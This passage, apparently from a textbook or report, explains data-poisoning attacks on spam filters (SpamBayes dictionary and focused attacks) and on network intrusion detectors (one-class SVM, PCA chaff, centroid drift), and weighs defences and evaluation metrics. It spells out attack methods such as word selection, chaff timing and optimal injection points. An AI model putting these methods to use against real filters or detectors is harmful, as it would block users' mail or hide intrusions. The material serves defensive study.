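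Rewriting spam with a language model could raise or lower the response rate. Afane and colleagues instructed the model to remove the deadlines and threats that push people to act quickly. They argue that a calm, professional tone makes recipients less suspicious, but their experiment measured detection, not behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite industry figures in which phishing operations that used AI achieved click-through rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Those figures compare the best AI results with a typical traditional one, and the campaigns may have differed in their targets as well as their wording. To isolate the effect of rewriting, researchers would have to send the original and rewritten versions of the same emails to similar groups of people, then count how many emails arrive and how many people respond.

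## Spam that trains a filter to block legitimate mail

Retraining helps a spam filter keep up with reworded spam, but it also lets anyone who can send an email contribute to the training data. An attacker can use this to make the filter block legitimate mail, which is a poisoning attack on availability. A spammer might do this hoping that users who keep losing messages will switch the filter off. A company bidding for a contract might do it to block a rival's offer.

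In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried both attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later account of the work, points out that BogoFilter, the Thunderbird email program and part of SpamAssassin use the same learning algorithm. How much the attacks would harm those filters depends on what else the filters use to classify mail.

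### How SpamBayes scores words and messages

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the calculation. The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. If the two classes are the same size, P(w) is simply the share of messages containing w that are spam. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

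score(w) = (s × b + N(w) × P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w. The neutral value b is 0.5 by default and its weight s is 1, so it counts as much as one training message.

To classify an email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores into a message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a statistical test that pools separate pieces of evidence. By default, it labels messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as "unsure".

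Some email programs put messages labelled unsure in a separate folder, where legitimate mail can go unread unless the user searches through the spam around it. Others leave them in the inbox, where the user has to deal with the unsure spam. Nelson and colleagues therefore consider it nearly as harmful to label a legitimate message unsure as to label it spam. A filter that labelled every message unsure would make no outright errors, but it would save the user no time.

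### Ordinary words in spam

The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, and the victim trains the filter on them as spam. Careful labelling does not prevent this, because the messages really are unsolicited mail. Nelson and colleagues assume only that the attacker can write the body of an email, but not its headers, and that the email enters the training data labelled as spam.

A made-up inbox of 500 legitimate and 500 spam messages shows the effect. The attacker adds ten messages, about 1% of the total, each containing both of these words:

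| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam containing it before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "quorum" | 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| "please" | 200 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The rare word shifts from strong evidence that a message is legitimate to mild evidence of spam, while the common word's weight as evidence hardly changes. The attacker gains most from rare words, but each one is less likely to appear in the victim's future mail, so the attack spam needs to include many of them.

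Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of the other words in it, and raising a word's score generally cannot lower the score of an email that contains it. The attacker should therefore include every word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send a whole dictionary, which is an indiscriminate attack called a dictionary attack. An attacker who expects a particular email can send just the words likely to be in it. This targeted version is called a focused attack. For example, a rival bidder could send the names of competing companies, their products and their employees.

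### Lost mail behind a tolerable accuracy

Barreno and colleagues tested three versions of the dictionary attack. One used the 98,568 words of Aspell, a spell-checker's dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The third simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word. They drew inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, from TREC 2005, a public email collection, and attack messages made up 1% of the training data. The filter labelled the test messages as follows, with some rounding:

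| Attack | Legitimate mail: legitimate | Unsure | Spam | Spam: legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Every word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Several metrics follow from these figures for a test set that is half spam, if accuracy counts every unsure label as an error:

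| Metric | No attack | Aspell | Usenet | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 82% | 73% | 52% |
| Spam labelled as spam | 80% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Legitimate mail labelled as spam | 0% | 12% | 24% | 83% |
| Legitimate mail labelled as spam or unsure | 3% | 35% | 53% | 95% |

The Aspell attack lowers accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points, which an operator could mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. But the share of legitimate mail kept out of the inbox rises from about 3% to about 35%, if messages the filter labels unsure are also kept out. Accuracy falls so little because an 18-point gain on spam offsets much of the 31-point loss on legitimate mail. If blocking a legitimate message counts ten times as much as missing a spam message, the average weighted error rises about sevenfold.

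With more spam in the test set, accuracy can improve under attack. If 90% of the mail were spam and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 82% to 95%. The break-even point is about 63% spam. The error rates might change somewhat in such an inbox, but Barreno found that the proportion of spam in the training data had little effect on the results of these attacks.

The user's impression can be just as misleading. If the email program delivers unsure messages to the inbox, the Aspell attack cuts the share of spam that reaches the inbox from about 21% to under 2%. The inbox looks cleaner, but 12% of legitimate mail goes to a spam folder that few people open. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the share of legitimate mail that does not reach the inbox, using the filter's actual thresholds and stating how unsure messages are handled.

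### The fate of one expected email

A focused attack may block a single message, so even the false positive rate barely registers it. Barreno and colleagues instead mounted 35 attacks and recorded what happened to each target. Attack messages again made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000, and the attacker guessed different proportions of the target's words:

| Target's words guessed | Labelled legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
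|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

When the attacker guessed half the words in each target email, the filter still labelled only 5.8% of targets legitimate. The attack success rate is 94% if an unsure label counts as success and 23% if only a spam label does. The rival bidder would probably want the offer in the spam folder, but an unsure label may be enough if the recipient checks unsure messages only after the deadline.

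The design of the experiment also affects these rates. Nelson and colleagues reported that 100 attack messages in an inbox of 5,000 changed the label of 32% of targets when the attacker guessed each word with a probability of 50%. Barreno reported nearly 100% in his thesis for the same numbers of messages. His attacker knew exactly half the words in each target, whereas the share varied between targets in the earlier experiment. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and later runs by the group also excluded short emails as targets.

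More runs don't necessarily make the estimate more general. Barreno averaged over 200 runs, ten for each of 20 target emails. The repeated runs on each email show how much the result varies with the rest of the inbox, but 20 emails provide only limited evidence of how it varies with the target.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

Barreno and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter learns from it.

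1. The defender draws three small training sets of 100 messages from mail already in use, each with a "quiz set" of 100 other messages whose labels are known.
2. For each pair, the defender trains one filter without the new message and another with it, and compares how many legitimate and spam messages in the quiz set they label correctly.
3. The defender repeats the comparison for 50 ordinary messages to see how much a harmless one changes the results.
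4. If the new message lowers either count by an unusual amount, more than three standard deviations below the median for ordinary messages, the defender leaves it out of the training data.

RONI rejected every dictionary message, along with about 3% of harmless messages. Without an attack, it lowered the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly from 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam labelled correctly from 80% to 87%. Accuracy on a half-spam test set therefore rose from 88.5% to 91%, although more legitimate mail failed to reach the inbox. The extra training made the process about 100 times slower in the unoptimised version. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI may reject a new type of spam that resembles legitimate mail, even though the filter ought to learn about it.

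RONI missed most of the messages in focused attacks. It removed 7% of them when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. RONI raised the share of target emails labelled legitimate from 5.8% to 19% when half the words were guessed, and from zero to only 21% when all of them were.

RONI averages harm over the quiz set, but a focused attack concentrates its harm on an email that has not arrived yet. The filter's labels for the quiz messages do not change unless those messages share many words with that email. Even including the target email in the quiz set might not help, because the loss of one important email would be well within the range caused by harmless spam. In Nelson and colleagues' first trial of RONI, which used small training sets and 50 test messages, some harmless spam reduced the number of correctly labelled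 legitimate messages by as much as 4.4 on average. Dictionary messages could be distinguished because each reduced the number by at least 6.8.

A defender who knows which emails matter could test the filter on them separately and reject any training message that causes it to block one. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of defences used at Google, recommends a similar check, in which a new classifier must accurately label a curated set of attacks and normal content before deployment. Such tests protect only the kinds of message they include. Some poisoning attacks are also designed to evade filtering. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) introduced StingRay, a targeted poisoning attack built to bypass existing defences, and found it practical in four classification tasks.

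### Moving the thresholds

The dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, which suggests moving the thresholds instead of cleaning the data. If the attack raised every score without changing the ranking, it would cause only a calibration failure. AUC would stay the same, and higher thresholds would undo the damage.

Nelson and colleagues tested a dynamic-threshold defence based on this idea. They trained SpamBayes on half the training data, scored the other half, and set the thresholds according to how much spam scored below them and how much legitimate mail scored above them. The filter then labelled no legitimate mail as spam at any attack strength they tried, and only a moderate share as unsure. However, it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the inbox, a weakness that results for legitimate mail alone would not have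 shown.

The word scores help explain why new thresholds are not enough. In the made-up inbox, "quorum" was stronger evidence of legitimate mail than "please" before the attack. Afterwards, "quorum" was evidence of spam, while "please" was still evidence of legitimate mail. Because the attack changes the order of the word scores as well as their level, legitimate emails with many rare words can rank as more spam-like than other legitimate emails, and possibly than some spam. AUC would show how often legitimate emails ranked above spam, but Nelson and colleagues reported only the labels.

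### How much poison is 1%?

Attack strength in these experiments is the attacker's share of the training messages, which makes the attack look much smaller than it is by word count. When 204 attack emails made up 2% of an inbox of 10,000, the Aspell version contained seven times as many words as the original mail, so the attacker controlled almost 88% of the training data by word count. The Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the original mail.

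The number of attack messages and the number of words in them are both valid measures of attack size. SpamBayes counts the messages that contain a word, so the number of attack messages determines how far each word's score can move. The number of words affects the attacker's effort and the risk of detection, since an email containing an entire dictionary is easy to notice. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 5,000 words, an attacker would have to split the Aspell dictionary across 20 emails, and would need about 2,000 emails instead of 100 to put every word into 100 training messages. A security evaluation curve for this attack should therefore state both the number of messages and their length.

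The effect of a given percentage of attack messages also depends on the size of the data set. When they made up 1% of the training messages, the Usenet attack caused SpamBayes to mislabel 36% of legitimate mail in an inbox of 10,000, compared with 53% in the inboxes of about 1,000. A tiny share of a very large collection can still be a lot of data. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains.

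### Does anyone poison mail filters?

Before the SpamBayes experiments, the industry disagreed about whether attackers could poison Bayesian filters, which, like SpamBayes, classify mail using word probabilities. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming noted that opinions tended to match what people sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said it had little effect. Paul Graham, who had popularised Bayesian filtering, argued that spammers could not guess the innocent words particular to each recipient, such as friends' names or terms used at work.

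Part of the dispute came from using one word for two attacks. Graham was discussing evasion, in which spammers add innocent words to get a message delivered. Postini also claimed that users who then reported such a message as spam would teach the filter to distrust the innocent words. Graham's argument has some force against that attack too, since a dictionary leaves out many names and much jargon. The SpamBayes results give an idea of how much these omissions protect the filter. The Aspell attack kept about 35% of legitimate mail out of the inbox, compared with 95% for the attack that included every word.

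Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Precision falls under this attack, but it does not measure how much legitimate mail the filter blocks. In the Aspell experiment, precision on a test set that is half spam falls from 100% to 89%, while the filter labels 12% of legitimate mail as spam and another 23% as unsure.

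Graham-Cumming also tried his own poisoning attack to get spam delivered. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one random, made-up word, which diluted the evidence against real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages through, and the false positive rate fell slightly. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

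The dictionary attack needs far fewer messages, but there is little sign that spammers adopted it. Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. But this is one specialist's experience, and victims could easily mistake a successful attack for a bad filter.

Large mail services provide clearer evidence of the opposite attack, which trains a filter to let spam through. Bursztein reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". These were integrity attacks, and he does not give their effect on the error rates. He also describes abuse of feedback systems to harm legitimate content, but his example is a flood of one-star ratings for the CNN app, not an attack on mail. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion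 and Replication* (2025) also studies an integrity attack, this time on text messages, in which training texts were deleted and duplicated so that a chosen word would count as a sign of legitimate messages.

Field reports from 2026 mostly describe evasion. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) reports that attackers used invisible characters to break up words before email filters read them. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails padded with text to mislead AI filters. Such padding can unintentionally poison a filter that catches the emails and then learns to associate their ordinary words with spam. An operator could check for this after each retraining by running the old and new filters on the same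 legitimate mail and counting the messages that only the new one blocks.

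## Traffic that trains an intrusion detector to miss attacks

Attackers tried to skew Gmail's filter so that it would let spam through. Network intrusion detectors are open to the same kind of poisoning because many learn from unlabelled traffic. These systems monitor network traffic and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in, a scan for weaknesses or an attempt to overload a server. Some, such as the open-source program Snort, compare traffic with a database of known attacks, so they can miss new attacks and even variants of old ones. Anomaly detectors instead build a statistical model of normal traffic and flag whatever does not fit it.

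Normal traffic changes with the time of day and as people adopt new applications, so operators retrain anomaly detectors regularly. They collect recent traffic, remove anything they know is malicious, and treat the rest as normal. Anyone who can send packets to the network can therefore add to the training data. An attacker can send harmless packets that resemble a planned intrusion, which can widen the detector's model of normal traffic until it includes the intrusion.

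The attacker succeeds when later intrusions go undetected, so the evaluator should measure the false negative rate on those intrusions and plot it against the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Accuracy would hardly change. In a test with 20,000 normal packets and 205 malicious ones, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% has an accuracy of 99% if it catches every intrusion and 98% if it misses them all.

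The false positive rate should stay the same along the curve. Retraining on poisoned data can shift a detector's threshold as well as its scores, so a rise in missed intrusions may only mean that the detector now flags less traffic of every kind. An evaluator can remove this effect by resetting the threshold after each retraining so that the detector always flags the same share of clean traffic. The false negative rate at the learned threshold is also worth reporting, because an operator who does not suspect poisoning will use that threshold.

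### Two settings of a one-class detector

Biggio and colleagues poisoned a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal examples without needing any malicious ones. They described each packet by 256 numbers, the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in its content. Two settings control the boundary. The first, ν, limits the share of training packets that may fall outside it, and they set it to 1%. The second, γ, controls how far the influence of each training packet x′ extends:

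influence at x = exp(−γ ‖x − x′‖²)

At a squared distance of 4, for example, the influence is 14% of its maximum if γ is 0.5 and 96% if γ is 0.01. The boundary follows individual packets closely when γ is large and is smooth when γ is small.

The normal traffic was about 1.7 million packets that a web server collected over five days in 2006. The malicious traffic was a public set of 205 packets from intrusions that exploit HTTP. Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on the first 20,000 packets of the first day and tested it on the first 20,000 of the second day plus all the malicious packets. They then added poison until it made up half of the training set, because they reasoned that an attacker could not realistically control a majority.

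Without poison, γ = 0.5 gave a slightly higher AUC10% than γ = 0.01, so it would look better in an ordinary test. But the score for γ = 0.5 dropped suddenly as the poison increased, and it was already the worse choice when poison made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets. With γ = 0.01, the score stayed almost the same until the poison exceeded 30%, then declined very slightly. This happens because the poison packets are outliers among the normal ones. With a large γ, the SVM forms a peak around each outlier and later accepts intrusions that land there, while a small γ produces a smoother model that gives the region around the outliers much lower scores.

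This is close to a worst case for the detector, because the poison had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the test set, as if every intruder had prepared the training data for their own intrusion. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker could do this by shuffling the bytes of a malicious packet, which makes the packet harmless but leaves its byte frequencies unchanged. They set the feature values directly rather than building packets. The poisoned detector might still catch an intruder whose packets looked different, and shuffling would not work against a detector that records sequences of bytes.

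At γ = 0.01, AUC10% barely changes when 30% of the training packets are poison, but the detector would miss nearly all the test intrusions at its own threshold. AUC10% doesn't reflect this because it measures ranking. With ν at 1%, the learned boundary leaves out at most 1% of the training packets. At least 29 in every 30 poison packets must therefore fall inside the boundary, and so must about 97% of the test intrusions, which have the same features. To benefit from the good ranking, an operator would have to reset the threshold using traffic known to be clean.

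The upper end of the AUC10% range is also impractical here, since a 10% false positive rate on the web server's 340,000 packets a day would cause 34,000 false alarms a day. Biggio and colleagues compared only two values of γ, which they chose to illustrate the problem, so the experiment shows that a test on clean data can favour the wrong setting, but not how often this happens.

### Extra traffic that hides a later flood

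Some anomaly detectors monitor a whole network instead of single packets. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned one such detector using data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites where traffic enters and leaves. The data recorded traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns in which the 54 volumes vary the most. On Abilene, four patterns account for most of the variation in normal traffic. The detector splits each set of measurements y into a part that these patterns explain and a remainder:

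y = y_normal + y_residual

The detector raises an alarm if ‖y_residual‖² exceeds a threshold. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, normally produces a large residual because the four patterns do not explain the volume it adds along one route through the network.

The attacker prepares for the flood by sending strongly varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route during the training week. PCA fits its patterns to the largest variation, so one or more of the four patterns shift towards this route, and the later flood leaves a smaller remainder. To produce the most effective chaff in the 2008 study, the attacker had to know how busy the first link was and add more chaff when its traffic was further above average.

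| Chaff added to the links along the route | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% extra traffic for one week | 8% |
| 10% extra traffic for one week | 24% |
| Growing by 5% a week for three weeks | 50% |

Rubinstein's doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, gives a sevenfold increase in the false negative rate for 10% extra traffic, rather than the sixfold increase in the table. Either way, the detector still catches most floods after one week of chaff at this level.

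The slow attack, which *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) calls Boiling Frog, exploits the retraining schedule. The paper's detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic after removing any anomalies it has detected. It might remove a sudden burst of chaff. A small amount is more likely to stay in the training data and shift the model enough that more chaff can go undetected the following week. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks. To compare this attack with a faster one, an evaluator needs to report how long the poisoning lasts as well as how much traffic it adds.

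The 2008 figures are false negative rates without the matching false positive rates, which matter because retraining on chaff also changes the detector's threshold. The 2009 study examined both kinds of error and found that poisoning upset the balance between them. With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector's performance began to approach random guessing. The 4% baseline describes one configuration on one network, and PCA detectors are hard to configure even without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues analysed a week of traffic from Abilene and another backbone, Geant, and concluded that tuning PCA to work well in practice required more robust techniques than those available.

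Using more than four patterns did not protect the detector. The defence proposed in 2009, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values affect less. It is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 12 to 60 raises the variance to 409 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. A few bursts of chaff therefore have much less influence on which patterns the detector learns. ANTIDOTE also sets its threshold using a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large remainders than the Gaussian distribution used for the original threshold.

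Rubinstein and colleagues found that ANTIDOTE had about the same error rates as ordinary PCA without poisoning, and far lower rates of both kinds of error under poisoning. It protected nearly all routes through the network. One of the attackers they tested knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. But they modeled this attacker as trying to evade ordinary PCA. An attacker who knew that the detector used the median absolute deviation would design the chaff differently, perhaps by spreading it over more of the week.

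Attacks designed around a defence can be much more effective. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied defences that remove unusual training points before the model is trained. They developed three attacks that got past a broad range of these defences, including some that judge each point by its nearest neighbours.

### How far an attacker can drag the centre

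The experiments so far measure what particular attacks achieved. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the least effort that any attacker would need against one simple detector. A centroid detector takes the mean of its training points as a centre c, and flags a new point x if it lies further from the centre than a fixed radius r:

‖x − c‖ > r

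The detector updates the centre after every point it accepts and ignores the points it flags. To make it accept a point A outside the sphere, an attacker has to drag the centre towards A using points that the detector accepts. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, which is plausible because an attacker who can observe the same traffic can calculate almost the same centre.

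They measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement:

D_i = ((c_i − c₀) · a) / r

Here c₀ is the original centre, c_i is the centre after i updates, and a is the unit vector pointing from c₀ towards A. D_i is the distance the centre has moved towards A, in radii. If A is three radii from c₀, the detector accepts it once D_i reaches 2.

For a single target, the false negative rate is zero until the attack succeeds, so it does not show how close the attacker is. Relative displacement, D_i, does show this, but a defender cannot calculate it without knowing the target. The defender can instead divide the total distance the centre has moved by r, which gives an upper limit on D_i for every possible target. Ordinary changes in traffic also move the centre, so a large distance is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

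The best point to inject lies as far towards A as the detector will accept, at c_i + r·a. Suppose the detector gives the new point a weight of 1/n and the old centre the rest, where n is the size of its training window. Then

c_{i+1} = c_i + (1/n)(c_i + r·a − c_i) = c_i + (r/n)·a

Each injection adds 1/n to the relative displacement, so D_i = i/n if the attacker controls all the traffic. With a window of n = 1,000 points, moving the centre by two radii takes 2,000 injections.

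A detector that never forgets is harder to move, because each new point is a smaller share of the total. If it starts with n points, the first injection adds 1/(n + 1), the second adds 1/(n + 2), and so on. The sum after i injections is at most ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs at least

i = n (e^D − 1)

injections, where D is the displacement required. For two radii and n = 1,000, that is about 6,400. Unlimited memory looks much safer, but it also prevents the detector from adapting to legitimate changes, which is the reason for updating it.

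| Target | D needed | Injections, window of 1,000 | Injections, unlimited memory | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest exploit tested | 0.058 | 58 | 60 | 5.5% |
| Hardest exploit tested | 0.179 | 179 | 196 | 15.2% |
| Point three radii away | 2 | 2,000 | 6,400 | 67% |
| Point ten radii away | 9 | 9,000 | 8.1 million | 90% |

The first two rows use distances that Kloft and Laskov measured for real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. All 20 exploit types they tested lay just outside the sphere, where unlimited memory gives almost no extra protection. The exponential growth in the attacker's effort helps only against targets that look very different from normal traffic.

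When a new point arrives, the detector could discard the stored point closest to it, which keeps the training set more varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated the best single step against this rule and found that the displacement still grew linearly. In data with many dimensions, the rule was even less secure than the simple average.

They also attacked a detector of this kind with real web requests. Its window held 250 requests, and the attacker had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of them, depending on the exploit. The centre moved at about half the rate calculated for the simple average, partly because not every combination of features can occur in a web request. The detector counted three-byte sequences, and finding the request that best matches a given set of counts is computationally hard. The attack approximated the ideal point by joining existing requests, which made the new requests longer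 and easier to notice. An attacker could place this content in a part of the request that the server ignores.

### When normal traffic pulls the centre back

The last column of the table depends on a more realistic assumption, that the attacker sends only a share ν of the traffic. (This ν has no connection with the setting of the one-class SVM.) The normal points have an average position at the original centre, so they pull the centre back. If the detector accepts every normal point, the expected displacement changes by

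ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

with each arrival. The attacker's points push the centre forward at a constant rate, while the pull of the normal traffic grows with D. The two forces balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

This agrees with the formula that Kloft and Laskov prove for the expected displacement after i arrivals:

E(D_i) = (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i) × ν / (1 − ν)

The first factor rises from 0 towards 1, so the expected displacement approaches ν/(1 − ν) but never exceeds it. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, and one with 20% by at most 0.25. To move it by D on average, an attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D), however long they continue. One sentence in the published paper has the inequality the wrong way round and implies that the attack fails on nearby targets, but the paper's calculations use the correct version.

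The limit matched the simulations closely. For the hardest exploit, the formula gives a critical share of 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%. For the easiest exploit, the critical share is 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% but failed with 4.5%. Kloft and Laskov summarise the requirement as 5 to 20% of traffic, although none of the 20 exploits needed more than 15.2%. They argue that sending this much traffic to a busy site would be very expensive. On a quiet server, reaching the same share might take only a few requests an hour.

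Attack effort depends on both the share of traffic the attacker controls and the time the attack takes. With a window of 1,000 and 16% of the traffic under the attacker's control, the expected displacement reaches the hardest exploit after about 3,300 arrivals, of which the attacker sends about 535. An attacker who controlled all the traffic would need only 179 injections. Counting injections alone would therefore leave out the effect of normal traffic.

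The formula also assumes that the average of the normal traffic stays fixed, but it changes over time, which is why operators retrain detectors. If it drifts towards the target, the attacker needs a smaller share of the traffic, and the detector may eventually accept the exploit without any poisoning.

### False alarms as a limit on the attacker

Moving the centre also moves the sphere, so some normal requests fall outside it and set off false alarms, which can expose the attack. The detector does not learn from requests it flags, so these requests stop pulling the centre back, and the attack can speed up.

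Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring the false positive rate and stopping the updates if it exceeds a limit α. In their mathematical model, the detector also returns to a safe earlier state. The expected displacement then stays below

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With α = 0, this is the earlier limit of ν/(1 − ν). With α = 0.5% and ν = 5%, the limit rises from 0.053 to 0.058. The share of traffic that an attacker is certain to need falls from 5.5% to 5.0% for the easiest exploit and from 15.2% to 14.8% for the hardest. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but the analysis no longer has to assume that the detector accepts every normal request.

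The attacker has to keep the false positive rate low to avoid triggering the safeguard, whereas an evaluator comparing detectors holds it constant to make the comparison fair. A study of stealthy poisoning should report the highest false positive rate reached during the attack, since an attack that causes hundreds of false alarms may trigger the safeguard before it succeeds.

Choosing α is difficult because ordinary fluctuations will keep the updates switched off almost permanently if it is too low, and the attack will go unnoticed if it is too high. Kloft and Laskov started with a false positive rate of 0.1% and settled on a limit of 0.5% after simulating attacks that made up different shares of the traffic. They estimated the rate from 500 normal requests, so each false alarm changed it by 0.2 percentage points, and the limit fell between two and three false alarms. A real network would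 provide far more data, and they suggest storing new traffic for a period such as 24 hours to estimate the rate reliably before the detector learns from it. Somebody still has to determine which flagged requests were harmless, and an attacker who deliberately sets off false alarms could stop the detector from adapting.

### Proof and experiment as evidence

Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security guarantees, because security depends on what an attacker could do as well as on what happens on average. Koh and colleagues' results support this argument. Defences that remove unusual points had seemed to work until someone designed better attacks, and more tests with the older attacks would not have revealed the problem.

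Experiments are still good evidence of weakness. The attack that succeeded with 16% of the traffic proves that an attacker needs no more than 16% for that exploit. The failed attack with 14% proves very little by itself, since a better attack might have succeeded. However, the theorem shows that no choice of points can produce the necessary displacement, on average, with less than about 15%. Together, the successful attack and the theorem place the minimum share of traffic an attacker needs between about 15% and 16%.

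The theorem concerns the average displacement, so an attacker might exceed it in a particular run, although the variation shrinks as the window grows. The version with a false positive limit assumes that normal traffic is distributed symmetrically around the centre along the attack direction. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption can fail for some types of feature, but point to their experiments as evidence that the limits still hold.

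The critical shares also depend on measurements of 2,950 web requests recorded at one German research institute and 69 attacks based on 20 exploits. A site with more varied traffic might need a larger radius to keep false alarms down, which would bring exploits closer to the boundary. The theorem would still be correct, but the critical share for the easiest exploit would no longer be 5.5%.

Biggio and colleagues point out that mathematical analysis requires a full model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to develop for a real application. The centroid detector is simple enough to model this way because each injection moves one point by a known amount. A new training point can change the whole boundary of a one-class SVM or rotate all the patterns in a PCA detector, and the published evidence described here for these two is experimental. An evaluator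 of either detector can report the smallest amount of poison that succeeded, but should describe it as an upper limit on what an attacker needs.

Recent systems add further components that an attacker might poison. Some use machine learning to detect drift, a change in the data large enough that a classifier may no longer be reliable. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on drift detectors in malware detection, where they serve a different purpose from the classifier and use different techniques. An evaluator could not tell from the classifier's false negative rate whether such an attack had worked, and would also have to measure how often the drift detector misses a real change, because each miss could leave an outdated classifier in service.

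## False alarms and overload in intrusion detection

Poisoning can make an intrusion detector miss attacks. Attackers can also target availability by making the detector block normal traffic, raise more alarms than anyone can investigate, or run too slowly to keep up. Some of these attacks poison the training data, and others target a detector already in use. Because intrusions are so rare, accuracy barely changes even when there are too many false alarms to investigate.

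### The base-rate argument

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, such as packets or log entries. Of these, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 90% of them. An attack then raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%:

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms a day | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 0.9% |
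| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(intrusion | alarm) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of events that are malicious, 0.0001 in this example. Because π is so small, most alarms are false. Catching every intrusion instead of 90% would raise the share of alarms that are real intrusions only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to a small installation that records 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even if the detector catches everything, its false positive rate has to be about 0.001% for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate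 is what limits a detector's usefulness. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when judging a test for it.

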